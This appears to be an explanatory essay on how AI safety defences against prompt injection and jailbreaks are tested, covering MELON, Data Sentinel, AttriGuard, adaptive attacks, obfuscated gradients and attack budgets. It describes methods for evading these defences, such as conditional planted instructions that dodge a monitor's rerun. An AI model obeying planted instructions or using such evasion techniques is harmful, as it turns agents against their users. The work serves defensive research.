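MELON first runs an agent normally and records each action the agent takes with its tools. It then runs the agent again, replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent tries to take the same action again, the user's request cannot be the cause, so MELON flags the returned text as containing planted instructions. This works best if the attacker doesn't know about the second run.

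The researchers tested MELON on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a collection of simulated tasks for agents. A language model wrote candidate texts to plant and revised them using feedback on how each had done, with up to 800 queries per scenario. Without knowledge of MELON, it succeeded in 76% of scenarios against an agent built on the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. By chance, it found texts that triggered the harmful action in the normal run only. The researchers then gave the attacking model full knowledge of the MELON paper and its implementation. It quickly learned to make the planted instructions conditional, so that they did not apply during a summary, and its success rate rose to 95%.

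Without MELON, the same kind of search succeeded in all the scenarios on this model. MELON stopped 24% of attacks by the uninformed attacker and 5% by the informed one, a difference of about 19 percentage points, so roughly four-fifths of its protection depended on the attacker's ignorance. These figures are rough, because they come from one model and the search varies a good deal from run to run. With 80 scenarios, chance alone could shift the 19-point difference by about 10 points either way.

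If an attacker knows about MELON with probability λ, the expected attack success rate is 76 + 19λ per cent. A company using MELON would not know λ and would have no reason to expect it to fall over time. Even if λ were zero, 76 per cent of attacks would succeed, so secrecy would not have made MELON effective against such a persistent attacker.

The other defence, Data Sentinel, gives its secret test phrase to a separate detector model. Its developers had reported that almost no attacks got past it.

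Here the attacker was a language model that the researchers trained by trial and error, after giving it the method section of the Data Sentinel paper. The attacker tried to make a model detect spam when it was supposed to judge the sentiment of a text, or the reverse. It got past the defence in every case. The redirected model was over 80% accurate on both tasks, about as accurate as with no defence. This accuracy measures how well the model did the attacker's task, so it is not comparable with MELON's attack success rates.

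The attacker's early attempts did badly even though it had read the method section. Its score jumped only after it found a few texts that partly worked and refined them.

The test was also harsher than Kerckhoffs's principle requires. Data Sentinel's secret phrase was its replaceable key, and the researchers calculated the attacker's score partly from how readily the detector produced that phrase, so the attacker received feedback that depended on the key. A test that followed the principle more closely would have hidden the real phrase and let the attacker practise with made-up ones. The attack might well have succeeded anyway. The successful text that the researchers published does not mention a secret phrase. It redefines the model's job so that the attacker's task seems to be part of it. A detector misled by such a text would probably repeat any phrase, so the attacker apparently had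 no need to know the real one.

### Knowing the defence is different from seeing the weights

Kerckhoffs's principle assumes that an attacker knows how the defence works, which can vary separately from whether they have white-box access to the model. People sometimes reject the principle for AI because they think it gives every attacker that access.

| | Sees only what the system returns | Sees the weights |
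|---|---|---|
| **Does not know the defence** | A contestant attacking an agent without being told that MELON protects it | Someone who downloads an open-weight model without knowing how its developer trained it to refuse |
| **Knows the defence** | A contestant who has read the MELON paper | Someone who downloads the same model and has read about its refusal training |

Carlini and colleagues say that developers should assume an attacker knows the defence even in black-box threat models. Nasr and colleagues needed to know how the MELON defence worked to run their informed search against it, but the method does not require the model's weights.

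Kerckhoffs worried mainly that too many people would hold the secret. This worry applies less to the weights of a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because users never receive a copy. The developer can reasonably assume that an attacker lacks the weights, as long as the threat model states this assumption and the servers are secure. The passwords and encryption keys that protect the servers, rather than the weights, serve as the key in Kerckhoffs's sense, and the developer can replace them after a leak.

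The assumption fails once the developer publishes the weights, and it may fail if someone steals them.

### What secrecy is good for

Secrecy can delay an attacker. According to a wiki article, *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, the British codebreakers who attacked Enigma, Germany's cipher machine in the Second World War, were held up because they did not know how the keyboard was wired to the rotors. The article nonetheless warns against relying on such secrets.

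Some of Kerckhoffs's contemporaries argued that wartime orders mattered for only three or four hours, so a cipher that took that long to break was good enough. Kerckhoffs replied that some messages stay sensitive for longer, such as reports from a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. Once the enemy had solved one message, it could also immediately read every other message encrypted with the same key.

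Both sides of this argument apply to AI. Even a few days' delay may help if a company uses the time to find and fix a weakness. The delay is worth less when the attacker wants instructions for making a weapon, because those remain useful long after the company blocks the jailbreak. A jailbreak that one person spent weeks finding may also work for thousands of others within minutes of its publication.

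Obscurity can also stop less capable attackers, as one layer among several. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition in which people attacked agents without knowing that a defence might be present. In the scenario that tested the MELON defence, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning on when MELON was absent, and 0.4% when it was present. Against GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting, the success rate was slightly higher with MELON (2.4%) than without it (1.9%). These figures cover a single scenario and contestants of very mixed skill. It is also impossible to tell from them how much of the drop for Gemini was due to secrecy, because no group of contestants knew about MELON.

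Publishing a defence helps attackers. The informed attack on MELON used the published paper and implementation. But secrecy also slows down people who would report a weakness. Carlini and colleagues urge researchers to release their code and the trained models they tested, preferably with a simple script that runs the whole defence. They mention that analysts of defences from a 2018 conference spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as testing them. Published code also helps others catch mistakes, since it has to contain details that a short paper may leave out.

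The case for publishing an academic defence that protects nobody yet seems clear. A company with millions of users has a better reason to withhold its filter's code, but it should still test the filter against people who have that code and base its safety claim on their results. It can also report the success rate of uninformed attackers, to show how much protection would be lost in a leak. Carlini and colleagues would give this rate very little weight. They see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence, and call resistance to one a bare minimum. An earlier paper had included such an attacker only to show that some defences failed even then, and its authors came to regret not making this purpose explicit.

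### What developers tell outside testers

Some companies already give selected testers much more information than they give the public. In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI described their work with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart, CAISI. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* calls the collaborations voluntary. According to CyberScoop, a security news site, the companies gave government researchers access to models, classifiers and training data. The law firm Burges Salmon also lists documentation, non-public tools and details of the safeguards among the things shared.

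Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving both institutes several early versions of its constitutional classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks. The institutes tested versions of the classifiers on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release, and their red-teamers found a range of vulnerabilities before and after deployment. These testers are much closer to the attacker Kerckhoffs had in mind than someone typing into the public chatbot is, although access to a classifier's training data goes beyond knowing its general design.

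Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses, also produce evidence about defences. Anthropic includes red-teaming through its bounty programme in its analysis of whether the ASL-3 safeguards work. To interpret such a result, readers need to know what the company told the bounty hunters. If they knew only that some kind of filter existed, their failure to get past it is weak evidence of how it would hold up if its details leaked. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give human attackers details of every defence in the system, even though the contestants in their own competition had no such details.

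Informed testers can also lose access. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 to approved partners only, and ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) reports that AISI was not among them. eWeek notes that testers previously worked with early safeguards and classifier data, and that their findings led to changes in Anthropic's defences. AISI could still find weaknesses in Mythos 5.1 later, but too late for Anthropic to fix them before launch.

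## What happened when published defences met attacks designed for them

An attacker who knows how a defence works can use that knowledge to build an adaptive attack, which is one designed or optimised against that particular defence. Since 2017, researchers have repeatedly used adaptive attacks on defences with good published results and found that most gave little protection.

### What makes an attack adaptive

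Suppose a filter blocks any prompt that contains a string of random-looking characters, and a tester tries 10,000 old jailbreak prompts on it. The test is large but static, because the tester would have used the same prompts on any other filter.

A second tester uses GCG, a program that searches for a short string to add to a harmful request so that the model will answer it. GCG runs 500 rounds of 512 queries to the model, or 256,000 queries in total, to find a string of about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). The attack is strong but generic. Its strings usually look random, so the filter blocks nearly all of them, and the tester may conclude that the filter works.

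A third tester reads a description of the filter and changes the program so that it considers only ordinary sentences. This attack is adaptive, even if it uses far fewer queries than GCG did.

Attacks can also adapt through feedback. A program that repeatedly submits prompts to the whole system, including the filter, and builds on the most successful ones will move towards prompts that the filter misses. It can do this even without any information that a filter exists, as the uninformed search against MELON did.

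An adaptive attack can still be weak, for example if a developer tries only three prompts written to get past a particular filter. Nasr and colleagues therefore ask for attackers who change their strategy to counter the defence's design and spend considerable resources doing so.

### Why a static test can only understate the danger

Let A be the set of attacks that a threat model allows, T the attacks in a static test, and p(a) the probability that attack a succeeds. Every attack in T is also in A, so

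max over a in T of p(a) ≤ max over a in A of p(a).

A safety claim puts an upper limit on what an attacker can achieve, but a test can establish only a lower bound. Adding thousands of old prompts to the test set may raise that bound a little, but the set will still lack the attacks that somebody would write after seeing the defence.

Many static tests report an average over T, which is lower still. If 10 of 1,000 prompts always get past a filter and the rest never do, the average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who sends any one of those ten always succeeds.

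A measured attack success rate can exceed the true rate for other reasons. The judge may count harmless answers as successes, a small sample may by chance include too many successful attacks, or some test attacks may need capabilities that the threat model rules out. If the testers avoid these problems, any error in a static test makes the defence look stronger than it is.

Sometimes the bound is too low to be informative. Nasr and colleagues tested GPT-5 Mini, with no defence, on the standard attack text from AgentDojo, the collection of simulated agent tasks. The attack succeeded in 0% of scenarios, so even a defence that did nothing would have had a perfect score on the static test with this model. An automated search for better attack texts succeeded in 75% of scenarios.

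Adaptive tests also give only lower bounds, since nobody can try everything in A, but the bounds are usually much higher.

### Image classifiers and obfuscated gradients

The early retests concerned images. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. A detector is a second model that checks for signs of tampering. Nasr and colleagues cite this work as showing that an attacker can fool a classifier and its detector at the same time.

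A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had just accepted. All nine claimed to withstand white-box attackers. The paper excluded defences with mathematical proofs and one that claimed only black-box security. Its attacks stayed within each defence's stated threat model, including the limit on how far an attacker could change an image, so a successful attack contradicted the claim made for that defence. The attacks defeated six defences completely and one partially.

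These seven shared a fault related to how attacks on image classifiers work. The attacker computes a gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to raise the classifier's loss fastest. The attacker changes the image slightly in that direction, recomputes the gradient, and repeats until the classifier makes a mistake. Developers train classifiers in much the same way, but they adjust the weights instead of the image to reduce the loss.

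A defence has obfuscated gradients if its design makes these gradients useless to the attacker. The altered images that fool the classifier still exist, but the usual search no longer finds them. Athalye and colleagues describe three ways in which this happens:

- The defence includes a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding each pixel to one of a few values.
- The defence makes random choices, so that a gradient computed for one choice is misleading for the next.
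- The defence passes the image through a very long chain of calculations, and the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control.

Each has a remedy. Let f be the classifier and g a step that cleans up the image first, so that the system computes f(g(x)). If g rounds the pixels, a tiny change to x usually leaves g(x) exactly as it was. The gradient is then zero, and the search has no direction to follow. But a cleaned image has to look much like the original, so g(x) ≈ x. The attacker can run the image through g as normal and then calculate the gradient as though g had left it alone:

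∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), evaluated at z = g(x).

The estimated gradient is slightly wrong at each step, but good enough over many steps. If a defence changes the image at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random changes. If a defence uses a long chain of calculations, the attacker rewrites the problem so that the search avoids the chain.

With these methods, Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to between 0% and 9% for the six defences they defeated completely, and to 55% for the seventh. The papers on three of the six also proposed adding adversarial training, and the figures for those three are for the defence without it.

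The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training, which means training a classifier to label attacked images correctly. Madry and colleagues generated new attacks against the current version of the model throughout training, and their classifier still got 47% of images right when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.031 of its range. Na and colleagues generated their strongest attacks on an earlier model and reused them. Their classifier got 15% right, even though the attacker could change each pixel only half as much. Other differences between the two systems may have contributed, but the result is what one would expect if training on a fixed set of attacks mainly teaches a model to resist that set.

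### Accuracy that rises under attack

A paper's own results often contain signs of obfuscated gradients, and Athalye and colleagues list several to check for. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if the black-box attack works better, something is wrong with the white-box attack. An attack that takes many small steps should beat one that takes a single large step. Allowing larger changes to an image should make attacks succeed more often, and allowing unlimited changes should make them always succeed. Results that break any of these rules are warning signs, as are cases where random guessing finds a successful attack that the gradient-based method missed.

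If a classifier becomes more accurate under attack, the attack is probably faulty. Carlini gave an example in a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, using a defence from IEEE S&P, a top security conference. The classifier was 92% accurate on ordinary images, and accuracy rose to about 100% when he ran the developers' own attack on some of the images. The attack was supposed to increase the loss but was evidently reducing it. He changed one character in the code to reverse the direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

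*(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) describes a paper that claimed 83% accuracy without an attack and 94% under attack. According to Carlini, the explanation he received was that the defence removes noise from the images, which makes them easier to classify. He replied that, if so, leaving the image unchanged would be a stronger attack than the one used in the paper.

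The same paper claimed over 60% accuracy on handwritten digits when the attacker can change every pixel by up to 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. This is impossible, because such an attacker can turn every picture into the same plain grey square, and a classifier can then only guess among ten digits and be right about 10% of the time. Carlini changed one line of the test code and accuracy fell to 0%.

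Carlini's account of the authors' replies shows how hard such a dispute can be to settle. They told him the published code was incomplete and released a new version, with a component the paper had not mentioned. He broke it with another one-line change. They sent a third version, which differed from the second by some 300 lines, and he broke that too. Each version was arguably a new defence, so it was no longer clear which one the paper's original claim was about.

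By 2020, many developers were trying to test their own defences with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen defences from major conferences whose developers had tried this, and got past all of them. They call typical adaptive tests incomplete. A paper that reports an adaptive attack may therefore have tested only a weak one, so readers need to know what the attack did and how hard its designers tried to improve it.

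### Twelve defences for language models

When researchers turned to language models, many went back to static tests. Nasr and colleagues think that testing of language-model defences is now worse than testing of image defences was ten years ago. Their retest, from October 2025, covers twelve defences of four kinds. The two that rely on a secret, MELON and Data Sentinel, appeared in the previous section. The other ten work as follows:

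- **Prompting.** Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted text. RPO adds a passage, found by automated search, that makes the model more likely to refuse harmful requests.
- **Training.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign retrain the model on examples of attacks.
- **Filtering.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor use a separate detector to look for hostile text.

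The researchers used four families of attack, none of them fundamentally new. In each, the attacker repeatedly proposes some texts, scores them against the defended system and uses the best to produce the next batch. The first family uses gradients, which the researchers found unreliable for text and used against only one defence. The second is reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that defeated Data Sentinel. The third is the search they ran against MELON, in which a separate language model grades each text from 1 to 10. The fourth is attacks by people, who took part in a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

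Against RPO, reinforcement learning reached a 98% attack success rate and the gradient attack 96%. Reinforcement learning succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Against StruQ, the attack had to make the model print a particular phrase instead of doing its task, and it always succeeded. MetaSecAlign had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo's static attacks, but the search attack reached 96%.

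Automated attacks can also score highly without exposing a weakness in the defence. The model used to attack StruQ got a high score by repeating a string many times, because language models tend to continue a repeated string. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

The table gives results for the remaining defences on the same AgentDojo scenarios as for MELON, with the same limit of 800 queries. The static attack is AgentDojo's standard text. The search counts as successful in a scenario if any of the texts it tried worked. The last column gives the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that the agent completed without an attack.

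| Defence | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

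These and the other figures from the retest come from the October 2025 preprint. The paper, by Nasr and colleagues, is also in the programme of the 2026 USENIX Security conference under the same title.

The preprint's summary contrasts success rates above 90% for adaptive attacks with the near-zero rates that most of the defences' developers had originally reported. Those developers used other models and other attacks, so the two sets of figures come from different tests. When Nasr and colleagues ran a static attack themselves on Gemini 2.5 Pro, it succeeded 15–28% of the time against five of the six defences in the table. For these five, the fairer comparison is from 15–28% to 90–99%, which is still a very large rise.

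PIGuard did best of the six on Gemini, reducing the search's success rate from 100% to 71%. But the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 74% to 39%. An agent that completes about half as many tasks will also carry out fewer of an attacker's instructions, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from recognising attacks.

On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting was associated with a drop in attack success from 75% to 47%, although Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences make a model no more robust. They expect a larger search would succeed against GPT-5 Mini too. The experiment doesn't show this, but they may well be right, since the search gives quite different results from one run to the next.

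Adaptation to the defence also explains only part of the rise. The static attack had one text per scenario, while the search had up to 800 tries. The success rate rose from 30% to 100% even on the undefended Gemini model, where there was no defence to adapt to. Much of the search's success probably came from finding a better attack on the model, which the defence then failed to stop.

### People against the search

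The researchers compared the search with the human contestants on 29 scenarios that both had attempted. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one contestant succeeded in each.

This comparison favours the contestants, because hundreds of people were competing with a single run of a program. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two more scenarios than the search, and the search did better than the other two people. A very good human attacker and the search might be about equally strong, with a crowd stronger than either.

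The contestants' results partly answer the objection that the automated attacks used information a real attacker would rarely have. When the search attacked a filter, it received the filter's confidence score after each attempt. The contestants saw no scores and knew nothing about the defences. However, they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it read their text, which someone who plants instructions in a stranger's email usually can't do.

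The success rate per submission is harder to interpret. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 23.8% succeeded with the PromptGuard filter. These two groups of submissions are not comparable, because contestants chose their own challenges, varied greatly in skill and could submit as often as they liked. PromptGuard is unlikely to have helped the attackers.

### How much does choosing the attack for the defence matter?

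The search against the twelve defences combined adaptation with much more effort, so it cannot show how much adaptation contributes by itself. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) comes closer to isolating adaptation. It used 100 harmful requests and nine existing jailbreak techniques, and the attacker only chose one technique for each request. An attacker who ignored the defence picked the technique that worked best on the undefended model, while a defence-aware attacker picked the one that worked best once the defence had reacted. Both attackers had the same techniques and observations.

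The defence estimates how likely each possible first token of an answer is to lead to a harmful answer, then makes the risky ones less likely. Zhou and Wang use it as a measurement tool and don't propose deploying it. Fully measuring the risk of one prompt can take 10,000 sample answers.

The results are average risks, meaning the estimated probability that the model gives an answer that a judge model counts as harmful. They cover only the 100 most likely first tokens, and they are not attack success rates, which measure the share of requests where an attack succeeds.

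| Model | Risk with the defence, attacker ignores it | Risk with the defence, attacker is defence-aware |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

With the defence switched off, the order reverses. On Gemma 3, the defence-aware choices scored 0.91 and the others 0.97, so a tester who ranked attacks on the undefended model would have discarded some that work better against the defended one.

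On Gemma 3, the two attackers chose entirely different techniques in only 14% of cases. These cases are too few to explain a gap of 0.30, so a good part of the gap must come from ties, where several techniques looked equally strong against the undefended model but the defence weakened some of them much more than others.

Adaptation made almost no difference on Qwen 3.8. About 40% of the openings that Zhou and Wang measured there were risky, compared with 93% on Gemma 3, so the defence had many more safe openings to steer the model towards. None of the nine techniques did well against it, though an untested one might. Zhou and Wang also built a new attack that used feedback from the defence, and tried it on Gemma 4. With the defence off, it scored 0.79, compared with 0.63 for the best single old technique, but with the defence on, both scored just under 0.40.

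### A defence whose developers ran the adaptive test

Some developers now test their own defences with attacks designed for them. In *AttriGuard*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present a defence against prompt injection and attack it with a modified version of the search from the 2025 retest. Whenever an agent proposes an action, AttriGuard runs the agent again on a copy of the outside text with most of the commands removed by another model. If the agent no longer proposes a similar action, the commands probably caused it, so AttriGuard blocks the action.

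AttriGuard stopped every attack from four static templates. For the adaptive test, He and colleagues gave the attacking model a description of the defence, a record of what it had blocked, and up to 200 queries for each of 61 scenarios. The attacker succeeded in 4 scenarios on Gemini 2.5 (6.6%) and 6 on Llama 3.3 (9.8%). Raising the limit to 500 queries on Gemini produced no further successes.

All the successful attacks were meant to get the agent to visit a certain website. An agent might reasonably visit a website while doing what the user asked, so the planted text only had to mention that more information was available there. It contained no command for AttriGuard to remove.

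Carlini took part in all the retests from 2017 to 2025, so results from a separate group are useful. One such group, He and colleagues, also retested earlier defences. On Gemini 2.5, the attack success rate against PIGuard rose from 5% under static attack to 52% under a search-based attack. Against PromptArmor, which asks a language model to delete planted instructions, it rose from 0% to 30%. The ranking of the defences also changed. MELON had tied with AttriGuard at 0% under static attack but did worst of all under the search, at 82%.

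Nasr and colleagues broke MetaSecAlign in 96% of scenarios, while He and colleagues later broke it in 25%. The later search had a smaller query budget, but that doesn't seem to explain the gap. Half of the earlier search's successes took 37 queries or fewer, so it had broken nearly half of its scenarios before reaching a fifth of the later search's limit. Differences between the scenarios may explain some of the gap, but the later search may also have been weaker. If so, it probably also understated how often AttriGuard fails.

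The 6.6% is also uncertain because it comes from only 61 scenarios, so chance alone leaves a range of roughly 2% to 16%. In addition, the adaptive test used a stricter setting of AttriGuard than the main measurements of usefulness did. The difference in usefulness is probably small, since on another model the stricter setting reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 71% to 68%. Even so, AttriGuard did far better than the other defences under the same search, and its developers reported how it failed. An attack by an outside team with a reason to break it would be a harder test.

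### Why developers test weakly in good faith

Most of the developers whose defences failed did not intend to mislead anyone. As Athalye and colleagues point out, a defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs only one that does. When a developer's own attack fails, the result looks the same whether the defence is good or the attack is bad. The developer has spent months on the defence and perhaps a week on the attack. It is natural to stop there and write up the result, whereas a successful attack would have sent the developer back to work. The noise-removal explanation for rising accuracy shows how easily a sign of a faulty attack can be mistaken for a strength of the defence.

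Standard tools make this worse, although they let readers compare results across papers that run the same attacks. AgentDojo, for example, comes with a set of static attacks. But these attacks are older than the defence being tested, and often older than the model. He and colleagues found that one of the oldest templates, which tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions, succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.5 in only 1.5% of cases, compared with 33% for a newer one. They suspect that developers had included the old template in the model's training data. A new defence tested on that template would look nearly perfect, mostly because the model already resists it.

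Researchers also lack a quick, reliable and strong attack for text. In his talk, Carlini said that he could tell within two days whether a defence for image classifiers worked, but that he didn't think anyone could do this for a language model. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter and see whether the loss rises, but can't change a word by a similarly small amount. And because "harmful" has no formal definition, the attacker has to optimise a substitute, such as how likely the model is to begin its answer by agreeing. The model may still refuse after such an opening, or help without one. Text offers fewer possible inputs than images do, so Carlini allowed that it might be easier to defend, but he worried that nobody would be able to tell whether a defence worked.

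For now, thorough testing of a language-model defence requires skilled people, and few academic groups can run a competition with 500 of them. Nasr and colleagues suggest two easier steps. Developers should spend some time trying to break their own defence by hand, since they know best where it might fail, and should release the code with a simple way for other people to type in attacks. For image defences, Carlini has offered to buy dinner for anyone who breaks the next one from a top security conference before he publishes his own attack.

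## How many attempts, how much computing power and how much skill

The attack budget is the number of attempts and the amount of computing power, money and skilled people's time that an attacker may use. A defence that looks nearly perfect against a small budget can fail most of the time against a larger one.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, however the earlier attempts went. All of k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the attacker succeeds at least once with probability

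1 − (1 − p)^k.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published results from a prompt-injection test by Gray Swan, a security company, that can be compared with this formula. *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025) lists the values from Anthropic's chart. The table compares them with the formula's predictions, which are based on the single-attempt success rate for each model.

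| Model | 1 attempt, measured | 10 attempts, measured | 10 attempts, formula | 100 attempts, measured | 100 attempts, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38% | 63.0% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 53% | 72.4% | over 99% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 51.1% | 58% | 85.6% | over 99% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 74% | 87.8% | over 99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 74% | 92.0% | over 99% |

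For Opus 4.5, the formula is nearly right at ten attempts but badly wrong at 100. The most likely reason is that some test cases are much harder to break than others. If each attempt on case i succeeds with probability pᵢ, the overall success rate within k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k. When the pᵢ differ and k is more than 1, this rate is lower than the formula gives using the average pᵢ, because further attempts on a case the attacker has already broken add nothing.

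All three figures fit a simple model in which each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of the cases and no chance in the rest. This model gives a success rate of 4.7% for one attempt, 34% for ten and 63% for 100. But another model fits just as well, in which each attempt has a 7.9% chance of success in 59% of the cases and a one in a thousand chance in the other 41%. With 1,000 attempts, the attacker would still break 63% of the cases in the first model, but 85% in the second. The published figures are therefore not enough to tell whether about a third of the cases are safe or would break after more attempts.

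Narisetty and colleagues cite the same figures as an example of a failure probability that approaches certainty as attempts are repeated. They conclude that such a defence reduces incidents but does not bound them. The probability may level off instead, but their conclusion still seems right, because an assurance that only 63% of attacks will eventually work is of little use to a company. Willison recommends designing applications on the assumption that a motivated attacker will find a way to trick the model.

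The comparison between models also depends on the number of attempts. With one attempt, attacks succeeded about 2.7 times as often against Gemini 3 Pro as against Opus 4.5, but with 100 attempts only about 1.5 times as often. Opus 4.5's advantage at 100 attempts looks larger when measured by the share of cases in which all 100 attempts failed, which was 37% for Opus 4.5 and 8% for Gemini.

### What one attempt contains

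Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5, the report that accompanied the model, says that thousands of expert red-teamers refined the attacks in an open competition, and that Gray Swan kept a subset that worked on several models. Each "attempt" in this test is therefore a finished piece of expert work. A beginner's ten attempts would probably have a success rate below 33.6%, and an expert who studied Opus 4.5 in particular would probably have a higher one. The card warns that determined attackers with time to work on specific weaknesses will likely reach higher rates.

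The card has one chart for instructions planted in outside data and another that adds jailbreaks and other direct attacks. Attack success rates are higher for every model in the combined chart. *Claude Opus 4.5*, thezvi's blog review of the card, seems to take the 4.7% from that chart. If so, the figures overstate the risk from planted instructions alone.

Narisetty and colleagues attribute the same figures to a different test, in which Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, targeted coding agents. The card's results for that test are far lower. Shade succeeded against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking (reasoning at length before acting) 0.3% of the time with one attempt and 10.0% with 200. It succeeded against the older Sonnet 4.5 17.7% of the time with one attempt and 70.0% with 200.

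With p at 0.3%, the formula predicts a 45% success rate within 200 attempts, which is higher than Shade's actual rate. Shade learns from its failures, so its success rate should have risen faster than predicted. Differences between the test cases seem to have outweighed whatever Shade learned.

Small tests also make success rates harder to interpret. When the agents operated a whole computer, Anthropic's safeguards reduced Shade's success rate against Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking from 14.2% to 9.1% at one attempt. But at 200 attempts, the rate was higher with the safeguards (92.9%) than without them (85.7%). All the 200-attempt results in this test are multiples of one-fourteenth, so there were probably 14 scenarios, in which case the two rates would differ by one scenario.

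An experiment may allow a set number of attempts per target but report the success rate per attempt. In tests of its browser extension, Anthropic let an automated attacker make 100 attempts in each web environment, but reported successes as a share of all the attacks the model encountered. Anthropic's post on prompt-injection defences gives this rate as 1.4% for Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. The attacker might have succeeded at least once in as few as 1.4% of the environments if all its successes fell in the same few, or in about 76% if every environment were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent. A customer who wants to know how often a persistent attacker gets through needs this share of environments, which could lie anywhere in that range.

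An attempt may also last for a whole conversation. According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, the testing company Promptfoo found that its jailbreak success rate against GPT-5.2 rose from a baseline of 4.3% to 78.5% when it used several turns. A limit of one attempt would restrict an attacker who sends one message much more than one who can argue with the model for an hour.

### Figures for newer models

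Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, did much better on a newer Gray Swan test. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes attack success rates of 0.2% at one attempt and 2.0% within 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The 15-attempt rate was 2.6% for Mythos 5, 5.9% for Sonnet 5, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The 2.0% and the 63.0% for Opus 4.5 come from different tests, so the gap between them doesn't show that the problem has almost gone away. The new test allows 15 attempts instead of 100 and uses different attacks and scenarios. TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site, reports that it has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and that it replaced the old test because Claude models had come close to the best possible score there. Breaking even one of 28 scenarios would give 3.6%, so the 2.0% can't be the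 share of scenarios that an attacker broke. It must be some kind of average, perhaps over many different selections of 15 attacks.

Attacks succeeded nearly three times as often against Sonnet 5 as against Opus 5 on Gray Swan's test, but less often against Sonnet 5 on a test of agents that use a web browser. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 reports that, with extended thinking on and no extra safeguards, attacks on these agents succeeded 31.5% of the time against Opus 4.8, 3.70% against Opus 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5.

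The attacker can also change between tests. In coding, Shade succeeded on 0.3% of single attempts against Opus 4.5, while VentureBeat reports that it succeeded on 7.03% against the later Opus 4.8. Both models were tested with extended thinking and no safeguards. Opus 4.8 may be less resistant to attack, or it may have faced a better attacker, since Gray Swan keeps improving Shade.

Even a success rate of 0.2% per attempt can matter, because a prompt injection attacker may not have to make the attempts one by one. Anthropic points out that a single text planted on a public web page can reach any agent that reads it. If 10,000 agents read the page and 0.2% of them follow its instructions, the attacker hijacks about 20 agents with one page. The number of attempts depends on how many agents visit the page.

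### Comparing attacks at the same budget

Jailbreak researchers often compare attacks with very different budgets. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two designs that many papers treat as equivalent. In a single-trial attack, the attacker optimises a prompt and then tests only the finished version. In a many-trial attack, the attacker keeps sending prompts to the target, and the attack counts as successful if any answer is harmful.

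Whether GCG or PAIR uses the larger budget depends on what the researcher counts. GCG, the string-searching attack, usually submits a single prompt at the end of its search. PAIR, in which one language model rewrites a prompt for another, may collect 60 answers, which is 60 times as many. But each of GCG's 256,000 queries is a forward pass, a single run of the model that predicts what comes next. Beyer and colleagues put PAIR at about 60,000 forward passes, not counting the judge, so by this measure GCG uses about four times as much.

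Someone with a copy of an open-weight model can run GCG's search on their own hardware and send the target only the result. PAIR has to query the target repeatedly, so the company running the target may notice dozens of similar prompts from one account.

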